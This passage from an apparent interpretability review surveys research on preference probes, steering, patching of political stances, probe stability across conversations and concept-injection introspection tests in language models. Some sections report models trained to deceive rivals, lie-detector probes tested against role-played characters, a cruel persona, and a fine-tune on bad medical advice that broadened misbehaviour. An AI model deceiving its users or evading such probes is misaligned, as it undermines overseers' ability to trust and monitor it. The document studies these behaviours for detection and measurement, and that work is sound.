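Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied all three tests to preferences between tasks in Gemma-3-27B, and some of them in Qwen-3.5-122B. Their labels come from the model's own choices. They drew 6,000 tasks from sources such as real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, showed the model two at a time in random order, and had it choose one to complete. From the choices they computed a utility μ for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, gives the formula:

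P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each win 50% of the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84% of the time.

To fit the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone. They read the stream around the end of the user's turn and used ridge regression on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they tested on a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

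### Valuing a task and describing it

A probe could predict the utilities this well just by recognising the kind of task, because the model prefers some kinds to others. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen did.

A better check is to keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 when the instruction gave the model one reason to like a task and another to dislike it. For example, the model might be told that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, then be given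 a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in one sentence, which expressed either fascination or boredom with a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the score for the task on that subject changed more than the scores for the other 49 tasks.

They also told Gemma to play a character who enjoys cruelty, and took readings at the end of answers that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless version of it. The harmless answers scored 4.52 higher on average without the character, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher with it, while the text-embedding probe still scored the harmless ones higher. This suggests that the direction tracks what the current character values. The evidence is limited because the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the user's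 request and in Qwen. In a different test, an instruction to lie made the text-embedding probe score false statements above true ones, so a reversal doesn't always require access to the model's activations.

That test was possible because the preference probe also separates true statements from false ones, even though it was trained only on task choices. The direction may therefore represent something broader than a preference between tasks, such as approval.

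### Pushing, removing and copying the preference

Gilg and colleagues steered the model's choice between two tasks by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% with the strongest negative push to about 99% with the strongest positive one. The strongest pushes were 6% of the average length of an activation, and random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose 6% after seeing results, which is a weakness, but that can't explain a swing this large.

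The earlier report found a shift of only about 17% on pairs where the model had no strong preference. That report used a direction from layer 31, near the layer where the probe reads utilities best, but in the later experiments steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. So the best layer for reading a stance can be a poor one for changing it, and a researcher who steers only where the probe is most accurate may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction.

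Removing the direction hardly changed Gemma's choices, which stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested, including layer 23. So the direction is enough to change the choice but isn't necessary for it. Gilg and colleagues think the choice depends on many directions, and that the others suffice when one is missing. They also suggest that removing any single direction, out of more than 5,000 dimensions, may be too small a change to matter. This second explanation fits their control badly, because removing random directions changed between 4% and 25% of the choices.

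In Qwen, even steering failed, although the probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's at the layers compared (0.946 against 0.874). The full range of pushes moved the choice by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and pushes up to 40 times as strong hardly helped. This is a clear case of accurate decoding without control, but the test had only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts and may respond differently to steering.

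Patching located the point where Gemma commits to a choice. The researchers showed it the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying it at all layers reversed 57% of the choices. Copying it at a single layer reversed more than half between layers 28 and 34 and almost none from layer 35 onwards. A probe can still read the preference from that token in the later layers, but the model apparently no longer uses it there. The activation partly encodes a position, "the first one" or "the second one". In a smaller sample, patching reversed 84% of choices when both prompts had the same tasks and still reversed 31% when the receiving prompt had two new tasks.

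### The same direction in other characters

A preference that a model displays may belong to the character it is playing, so Gilg and colleagues tested the probe on six characters besides the default assistant. The cruel character's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe trained on the assistant had predicted only what the assistant would like, its scores should have correlated with the cruel character's utilities at about the same level. They correlated at +0.243, which is a real difference but explains only about 6% of the variation. Across all 42 pairings of a training character with a different test character, the probe did better than the similarity of the two characters' preferences would predict.

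Steering carried over much more strongly. The assistant's direction moved the six characters' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. The cruel character chose whichever task the researchers pushed, including harmless ones. This is evidence against the direction working by making the model follow its character description more closely, since pushing on any task should then have made the cruel character choose the harmful one. In open-ended answers, a positive push made the cruel character more cruel but did not make the assistant any more cruel, so the direction doesn't encode cruelty itself.

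These results depend on details of the method. The earlier report used the same cruel character and found a correlation of −0.16 between the probe's scores and the character's utilities. Its probe read a different token and was trained on different tasks, and it is unclear which change caused the discrepancy. Transfer also nearly vanished, with a correlation of −0.10, when the researchers trained cruelty into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt. However, in a small Llama model with eleven milder or more hostile characters trained into its weights, the assistant's probe beat the similarity baseline every time. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe still works after further training changes a model's character.

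### Tracing a political stance

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used patching to study why a model's stance on a policy can change with the wording. They took 239 statements from tools that help voters compare parties and asked four Gemma and Qwen models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They drew 30 answers per prompt and converted each digit d to a score:

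s = (d − 4)/3

Scores run from −1 for strong disagreement, through 0 for neutrality, to 1 for strong agreement. Suppose a model answers 6 eighteen times, 5 nine times and 4 three times. These answers score 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the average is (18 × 2/3 + 9 × 1/3 + 3 × 0)/30 = 15/30 = 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.58. The whole interval lies above 0.1, so the model counts as clearly agreeing. If it also clearly agrees with the negated statement, that counts as a flip, because its stance should have reversed.

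Two of the six rewordings reverse the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable". The other four preserve the meaning but still shifted the answers. The shifts below are root-mean-square differences between the average ratings of the original and the reworded statement, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Rewording | Example | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | "to be requested by organizers" | 1.1 | 0.4 |
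| Cleft with "it" | "It is the vaccination certificate that …" | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cleft with "what" | "What the organizers … request is …" | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Noun for verb | "make a request for" | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Outright flips were most common when the rewording was supposed to reverse the meaning. Depending on the rewording, the flip rate ranged from 3.5% to 27% in the smaller Gemma model and from 0% to 14.3% in the larger Qwen model. These rates exclude pairs in which either statement got no clear answer. Larger models gave fewer clear answers, so their greater stability came partly with more neutrality.

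For the patching, Huang and colleagues ran the original statement, stored its activations at the final token of the prompt, and copied them one at a time into the run on the reworded statement. At each layer they tried the attention output, the MLP output and the full stream leaving the layer. They measured the distance between two sets of answer probabilities by how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one into the other. The restoration score is then

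R = 1 − (distance from the original after patching)/(distance before patching)

If rewording moves the answers 1.2 points away from the original and patching brings them back to within 0.3 points of it, R = 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75. Patching the full stream in the middle-to-late layers restored the original stance best. Attention and MLP outputs restored it much less, and in the larger models patching them mostly moved the answers towards neutral.

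Some of this follows from the architecture, because the model computes its answer from the stream at the final token after the last layer. Copying that stream there therefore restores the original answer completely, whatever caused the change. The experiment also shows how early the restoration begins. For the rewordings that reverse the meaning, the researchers patched only pairs in which the model had reversed its stance correctly, so those results concern how the model carries a correct response to "not" and don't explain why it sometimes ignores the word. Huang and colleagues describe the layers they found as sufficient for restoring the stance and don't claim that the change originates there.

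### Predicting when steering works

Gemma's near-total response to steering is not typical. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely across inputs, partly because of irrelevant biases, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked on average, but each often pushed individual answers the wrong way.

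Braun's thesis looked for signs in the training data that a steering vector would be unreliable. Suppose two pairs of examples give the activation differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 0.8, so the vector represents both pairs fairly well. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32, so the vector represents neither pair well. Across 36 sets of questions on Llama 2-7B-Chat, higher average cosines were associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Steering also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector.

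These predictors also work in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six of them on 38 datasets, and the average cosine correlated at 0.63 to 0.82 with how strongly steering changed the answers. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the spread within the two groups, did slightly better in most models (0.69 to 0.82). Both correlations remained after controlling for layer or dataset. In simulated data with a known true direction, the same measures were high when the steering vector matched that direction. A low cosine is therefore a reason to doubt that the stance lies along a single direction. However, the evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions.

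A steering vector that looks right can still fail to steer the model. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), in the most common kind of failure, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failed prompts, the model doesn't seem to represent the concept for that prompt. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that steering vectors contain a small component to which the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive. Steering with this component alone reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases, yet removing it barely changed the vector's direction. So two vectors that point in nearly the same direction can differ in how reliably they steer.

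### What a push can show about normal use

If pushing activations along the decoded direction doesn't change the output, the model may still use that direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers move disturbed activations back towards ones that normally occur. If so, those layers could undo a moderate push before it affects the output.

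A successful push may create a state that never arises in ordinary use. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations of a steered model. Because there are only countably many prompts and the activation space is continuous, even a tiny push will almost always reach a point that no prompt produces. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the later layers treat the result as unusual. But Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models, and the activations they found remained far from the steered ones.

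Suppose that in the Sydney case, adding a "false" direction makes the model stop agreeing with the user. This would show that the later layers can turn such a vector into disagreement. To test whether the model relies on the direction without steering, a researcher would have to remove it in calls where the model corrects the user unprompted and see whether the corrections stop. If they continue, as Gemma's choices did, the model must have another way to reach the same answer.

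## Repeated measurement across wordings, contexts and turns

A direction that controls a model's choices in one conversation may have no effect, or may mean something else, in the next. Researchers test whether a reading holds by changing one aspect of the call and taking the reading again. What they learn depends on which aspect they change and how they measure agreement between the readings.

### Six things to vary

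| What changes | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The same prompt on different hardware | Flip rate |
| Sampled text | The same prompt with new random draws | Intraclass correlation |
| Wording | A paraphrase | Flip rate |
| Question format | A rating scale instead of a described scenario | Correlation between the two orderings of models |
| Preceding conversation | The same question before and after ten turns | Margin score, correlation between turns |
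| Persona | The same question to an assistant and to a flat-earther | Cosine between re-estimated directions, AUROC of an unchanged probe |

A flip rate is the share of cases in which a verdict changes, for example from "true" to "false". For paraphrases, *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of wordings that get the most common answer. If seven out of ten wordings of the question about Australia's capital get "Canberra", the consistency is 0.7. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that it stayed fairly stable under paraphrase while individual answers fluctuated. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right with each of two wordings could be right with one wording and wrong with the other on as many as 60 questions.

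Some flips are improvements, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) records whether a flip moves towards the truth, and whether the model has visibly redone the calculation or merely switched its answer. A decoded stance can also change for good reason, so a truth score that changes after a user points out a real mistake is not a sign of a bad probe.

A correlation between turns shows whether conversations keep their order, and researchers have used it for affective probes. It ignores any shift that all the scores share. Suppose a probe gives three conversations scores of 1, 2 and 3 after the first turn, and 3, 4 and 5 after the fifth. The correlation is 1, although every score has risen by 2. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in the version that requires absolute agreement, counts that rise against the probe:

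ICC = (variance between conversations)/(variance between conversations + variance between turns + remaining variance)

The three variances here are 1, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 1/3.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used this measure to assess sampling noise. Three models each answered two survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times per respondent. The ICC was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures don't show whether the answers matched what the real respondents said. They also depend on how much the respondents differ, so even slight noise would produce a low ICC if a model gave everyone nearly the same answer.

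### How much noise to expect

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* has the model always pick the most probable token, assuming that this removes sampling noise and that any remaining differences come from the wording. But the arithmetic can still vary, as the Thinking Machines test showed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics cards also affect the output, and that calculating in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation.

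In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) traced rounding errors through the layers of two models. They made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and found that most vanished, while a few grew rapidly in the early layers. Larger changes outweighed the rounding errors and had the effect expected from their direction. The largest drift they report in the final vector, at 32-bit precision, was about 0.015, so a probe score computed with a direction of length 1 could change by no more than that.

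Even slight numerical noise can change the chosen token if two candidates are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" to create such a tie, then tried a grid of disturbances no larger than a hundred-millionth. The top token differed in 15% to 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points. So noise should affect a stance expressed in the model's output more than one decoded from its activations, at least until the sampled texts diverge. A researcher can measure the noise by running the same prompt several times, then disregard any difference between wordings that is no larger than the differences between those runs.

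### Comparing directions instead of scores

Another approach is to train a new probe under each condition and calculate the cosine between the resulting directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* did this for truth probes. Probes trained on bare statements mostly had low cosines with probes trained on the same statements preceded by an instruction to judge their correctness, but probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other.

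A low cosine between two vectors is hard to interpret by itself. Braun built steering vectors from the same questions in several prompt formats and found cosines between them from 0.07 to 0.86. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The vectors still tended to work well or badly on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. They agreed much less on individual questions, and in some pairs one vector tended to work where the other failed.

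In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how a relevant passage changes the direction between false and true responses to a single statement. They told four models to support or refute the statement, with or without the passage, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. In the early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles. The angle shrank sharply in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Part of each vector must reflect the instruction to support or refute, since the prompts for the true and false responses differ only in that instruction. The angle may therefore partly measure how the passage changes the model's processing of the instruction.

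### Reading the same answers throughout a conversation

The fullest study of drift is *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They wrote sets of yes-or-no questions in which "yes" was the factual answer about half the time. Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

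They put each question to the model as a user message and then supplied the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They read the residual stream at that one-word answer, which let them score answers that the model wouldn't have given. A logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions supplied the direction for "factuality". They then asked the same questions after each turn of a longer conversation, and summarised the readings in a margin score:

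margin = sum over all questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

Suppose there are two questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and the conversation reverses both readings. With invented scores:

| Question (factual answer) | Before: factual | Before: non-factual | Difference | After: factual | After: non-factual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
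| Do chakras emit measurable energy? (No) | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Do anatomists reject chakras as organs? (Yes) | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Margin | | | 6.0 | | | −3.5 |

A positive margin means that the direction still ranks factual answers higher overall, and a negative margin means that it now ranks them lower. The margin would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount, which is useful because a conversation can make all answers look less factual, as one in the study did. But because the margin is a sum, it can be positive even when one question has reversed. If the first difference had fallen to −2.5 while the second rose to 4.0, for example, the margin would be 1.5.

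### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a simple prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model's scripted replies comply, for example by placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After the announcement, the factuality direction separated factual from non-factual answers much less well. After two example answers, the margin was negative, meaning the direction had flipped. A direction for ethics, trained the same way, also flipped.

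The first direction probably tracked the answer that fit the situation, which in an ordinary chat is the true one. To separate factual truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the generic questions included. "No" was still the factual answer to whether sound travels through a vacuum, even where the game required "Yes". They used this more robust direction in the remaining experiments.

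### Conversations that reverse the reading

One test conversation was a published exchange about whether a chatbot is conscious. In another, the chatbot talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative in both cases. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, following the original user's messages as closely as possible.

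Gemma's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but it still got 95% of the general factual questions right after either conversation. Scoring accuracy on the consciousness questions assumes that the model has no experiences. The decoded stance therefore moved with the expressed one. Pandey found a different pattern in sycophancy, where a signal of falsehood was present while the model agreed with the user.

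The reversal could appear and disappear quickly. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about their consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the model criticises them. The margin then recovered much of the way but did not rise above zero. The researchers hadn't expected the added exchange to lower the margin for generic questions, but it did.

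Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness. So the presence of false claims in the context alone doesn't explain the reversal.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly, and the 4-billion version changed little. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't use it for the consciousness questions because even without a conversation it got only 52.2% right. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search had the same problem, often doing worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic and sometimes on generic ones.

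A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate direction at the token just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation in the context, the push made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". But in the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same before and after. A researcher who had tested steering only there would have wrongly concluded that long conversations don't change its effect. This experiment used a different token from the probing experiments, so it does not test whether the factuality readings influence the answers.

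### A changed belief, a role or a misread direction

The readings might mean that the conversation changed what Gemma holds true about chakras, or that the model represents the view of whichever character it is playing. Or the conversation might fall outside the range of contexts in which the probe's score means "factual".

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. Their best evidence is the argument between two chatbots, because a belief that reverses with every change of speaker is barely a belief. They also note that replayed conversations have about the same effect as Gemma's own. This is weaker evidence because only text passes between calls, so the two kinds of conversation should have similar effects whether they change the model's role or its beliefs.

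The role and the misread direction can both be correct explanations. A probe may follow the current character's view because its training examples never set that view against the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a small game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If all the training examples involve allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained on them could be tracking either one, and you can't tell which from high accuracy on more examples with allies. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will look like a truth probe that has inverted.

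Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. After this training, a truth probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value from the prompt. Still, the first probe's inverted score is not evidence that the model had lost the information.

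His results also show that training a new probe for every condition can wrongly suggest that some instructions reverse how the model represents truth. He gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen instructions to deceive and trained a new ally-only probe for each. These probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a reference instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

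Opposite-day examples removed one such ambiguity from Lampinen and colleagues' probe, but they don't separate the truth from the opinion of a character who sincerely believes in chakras. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on such characters. Three models played fifteen of them, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five samples as an ordinary assistant, and they counted that answer as its default belief.

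In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes tested separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328. A new probe, whose training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, scored 0.976. Across all three models, it never fell below 0.900.

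At least for characters set up by a short system prompt, the activations still contain a direction for the assistant's view while the model speaks as someone who rejects it. This makes the changed-belief explanation of the chakras result less likely but doesn't rule it out, because von Klinski and colleagues used single questions rather than long conversations and read a marker at the end of the answer instead of the answer word. Both studies included Gemma 3 27B, so a natural next step would be to run the new probe on the chakras conversation. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, that would mean the earlier probe had been tracking the role.

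Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role-play changes a model's words more than its truth readings. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and scored claims that are false today but that the character would have believed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The models defended the claims against a challenge 14% of the time. But training a model to give bad medical advice, which can cause much broader misbehaviour, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. That model defended false claims 56% of the time.

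The cosines between the original and retrained probes are another reason not to read too much into a rotated direction. A truth probe retrained on the misaligned model had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. After a deeper form of character training, the average cosine was lower, at 0.40, yet the readings moved less than in the misaligned model, with the characters' false beliefs rising by only 0.12.

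### Changing the labels instead of the call

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework called P-StaT, which uses statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements are true and some are false. Others are fictional, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, or synthetic, using invented names that no model should have seen.

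Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled the fictional or synthetic statements as true, retrained the probe, and checked which of the original true statements it no longer classified as true. If the first probe classified 1,000 of these correctly and the retrained probe missed 20 of those, the retraction rate is 0.02. Median rates across 21 models were below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings.

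In a second test, they put 100 of the fictional or synthetic statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was correct. The median retraction rates were much higher:

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, resembling real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, resembling fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional and true within the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |

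These two tests don't show that models have firm inner beliefs and unsteady outward ones. The first test never changes the call. The model reads the same statement and computes the same activations each time, and only the labels used to train the probe differ. The low rates show that the probe's boundary around true statements hardly depends on how a researcher classifies fiction and nonsense, but they aren't evidence that a stance survives a change of context. The second test changes the context but measures only the output. Comparing the stability of inner and outward stances would require running an unchanged probe while the 100 statements are in the prompt.

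In the second test, unfamiliar nonsense disturbed the models' answers more than familiar fiction did, and retractions clustered around ambiguous or borderline claims, such as that a violin is a string. Dies and colleagues could only estimate familiarity because they had no access to the training data.

### Political stances under argument

Studies of outputs can vary the context more freely because they don't need access to activations. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) presented 12 models with 19 economic statements from the Political Compass test, each alone and with an argument for or against it. They set the temperature to 0 and used a second model to classify each free-form answer as agreeing or disagreeing. They counted a stance as stable if its direction stayed the same when an argument was added.

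Models that leaned left overall had an unstable stance on 52% of topics, and right-leaning ones on 42%. The left-leaning models also took right-wing positions on 27.6% of topics, so overall leaning did not reliably predict a model's position on a single topic. Instructions to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person seldom turned a stable stance into an equally stable opposite one. Some of the measured instability may come from negation rather than persuasion, because the prompts with counter-arguments also negated the statement, and Huang, Padó and Weeber found that negation alone can make a model contradict itself.

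Kabir and colleagues also checked whether the spread of a model's answers to a single prompt predicts how it responds to arguments. They sampled 20 answers per statement, grouped them by meaning and measured the spread. Across ten models, the spread predicted unstable stances with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78, so for some models it was barely better than guessing. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly found that models which hedged more in their first answers were more likely to give way later. Resampling a single prompt is therefore an easy but unreliable substitute for testing a stance under pressure.

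### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

A questionnaire given to 25 models shows how inaccurate stable answers can be. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers to the rating questions grouped into five traits, and the models' scores on these traits correlated at 0.965 or more across runs.

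Some questions asked a model to rate a statement about itself, and others described a scenario and offered four responses. Both kinds targeted the same habits, but the rankings of models they produced were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067. Even a change that leaves the content alone can have a large effect. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models were very poor at giving the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

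Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary answers. The ratings correlated with the self-descriptions at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

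Noise in the human ratings can't explain a figure as low as 0.09. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, meaning how well each agrees with a repetition of itself, the correlation to expect between them is at most

√(R₁ × R₂)

The ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62. Even if the self-descriptions were perfectly reliable, the ceiling on their correlation with the ratings would be between 0.56 and 0.79, and Contreras's own estimates are almost the same. High reliability raises this ceiling but doesn't bring the actual correlation closer to it.

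A probe can look stable across some contexts and fail in another. One that von Klinski and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.906 when each answer followed its own system prompt and 0.901 when both followed the character's. They then gave it sums where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6 when the user had asked for square brackets. Its AUROC fell to 0.032, meaning it almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful.

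## Injection experiments that test whether a model notices a planted state

When a probe detects doubt in a model and the model denies it, either one may be wrong. In concept injection, a researcher adds the vector for a known concept to the activations while the model runs, then asks the model whether it notices anything. She knows what she added and when, so she can check the model's answer without relying on a probe. The text is the same with and without the injection, so a model that relies only on its context can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

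*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced this design and tested it on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. The planted concepts are mostly nouns such as "bread". A model that detects one reports that a topic is active, which is simpler than reporting a belief or a preference.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose the concept is "bread". To get a vector for it, the researcher sends the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream just before the answer begins, about two thirds of the way through the layers. She repeats this with many other words and subtracts their average:

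v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about [another word]")

In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. She fills in "Ok" as the model's reply, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. She adds the vector to the activations at the chosen layer from the line break before this question to the end of the answer. Sham trials are identical except that she adds no vector.

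The injection continues while the model writes, so it may push the model into mentioning the injected concept, such as bread. The model could then infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counts a detection only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

Here are invented results for 100 injection trials and 100 sham trials:

| Measure | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
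| Hits | "Yes" on 40 injection trials | 40% |
| False alarms | "Yes" on 2 sham trials | 2% |
| Hits with the right name | "Yes" and "bread" on 15 injection trials | 15% |
| Forced naming | "Bread" on 50 injection trials when the researcher writes the start of the answer | 50% |

The last measure comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a model that always says "yes" scores 100% on both. Naming the concept is also weak evidence on its own, because a strong enough push towards "bread" will make a model write the word. A correct "yes" is more interesting, because the vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

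### Lindsey's criteria and results

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness if its description of its state meets four criteria, including that it is accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but not grounded, because it learned this in training and would give the same answer whatever its activations were. The state must also influence the description internally, which excludes a model that discovers its obsession with bread by rereading its own answers.

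The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to have registered that it is in the state, rather than simply translating the state into words. If someone stimulates a model until it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the sentence is accurate, but the model may have registered nothing until the word came out. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this criterion. The model has to take some further step to get from an active concept of bread to "yes, I detect an injected thought", but he doesn't claim to have found the representation behind that step.

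Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials with no injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Base models raised many false alarms and never did better than chance.

The explanation at the start of the conversation also helped. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. So a developer can't rely on a model to volunteer such information.

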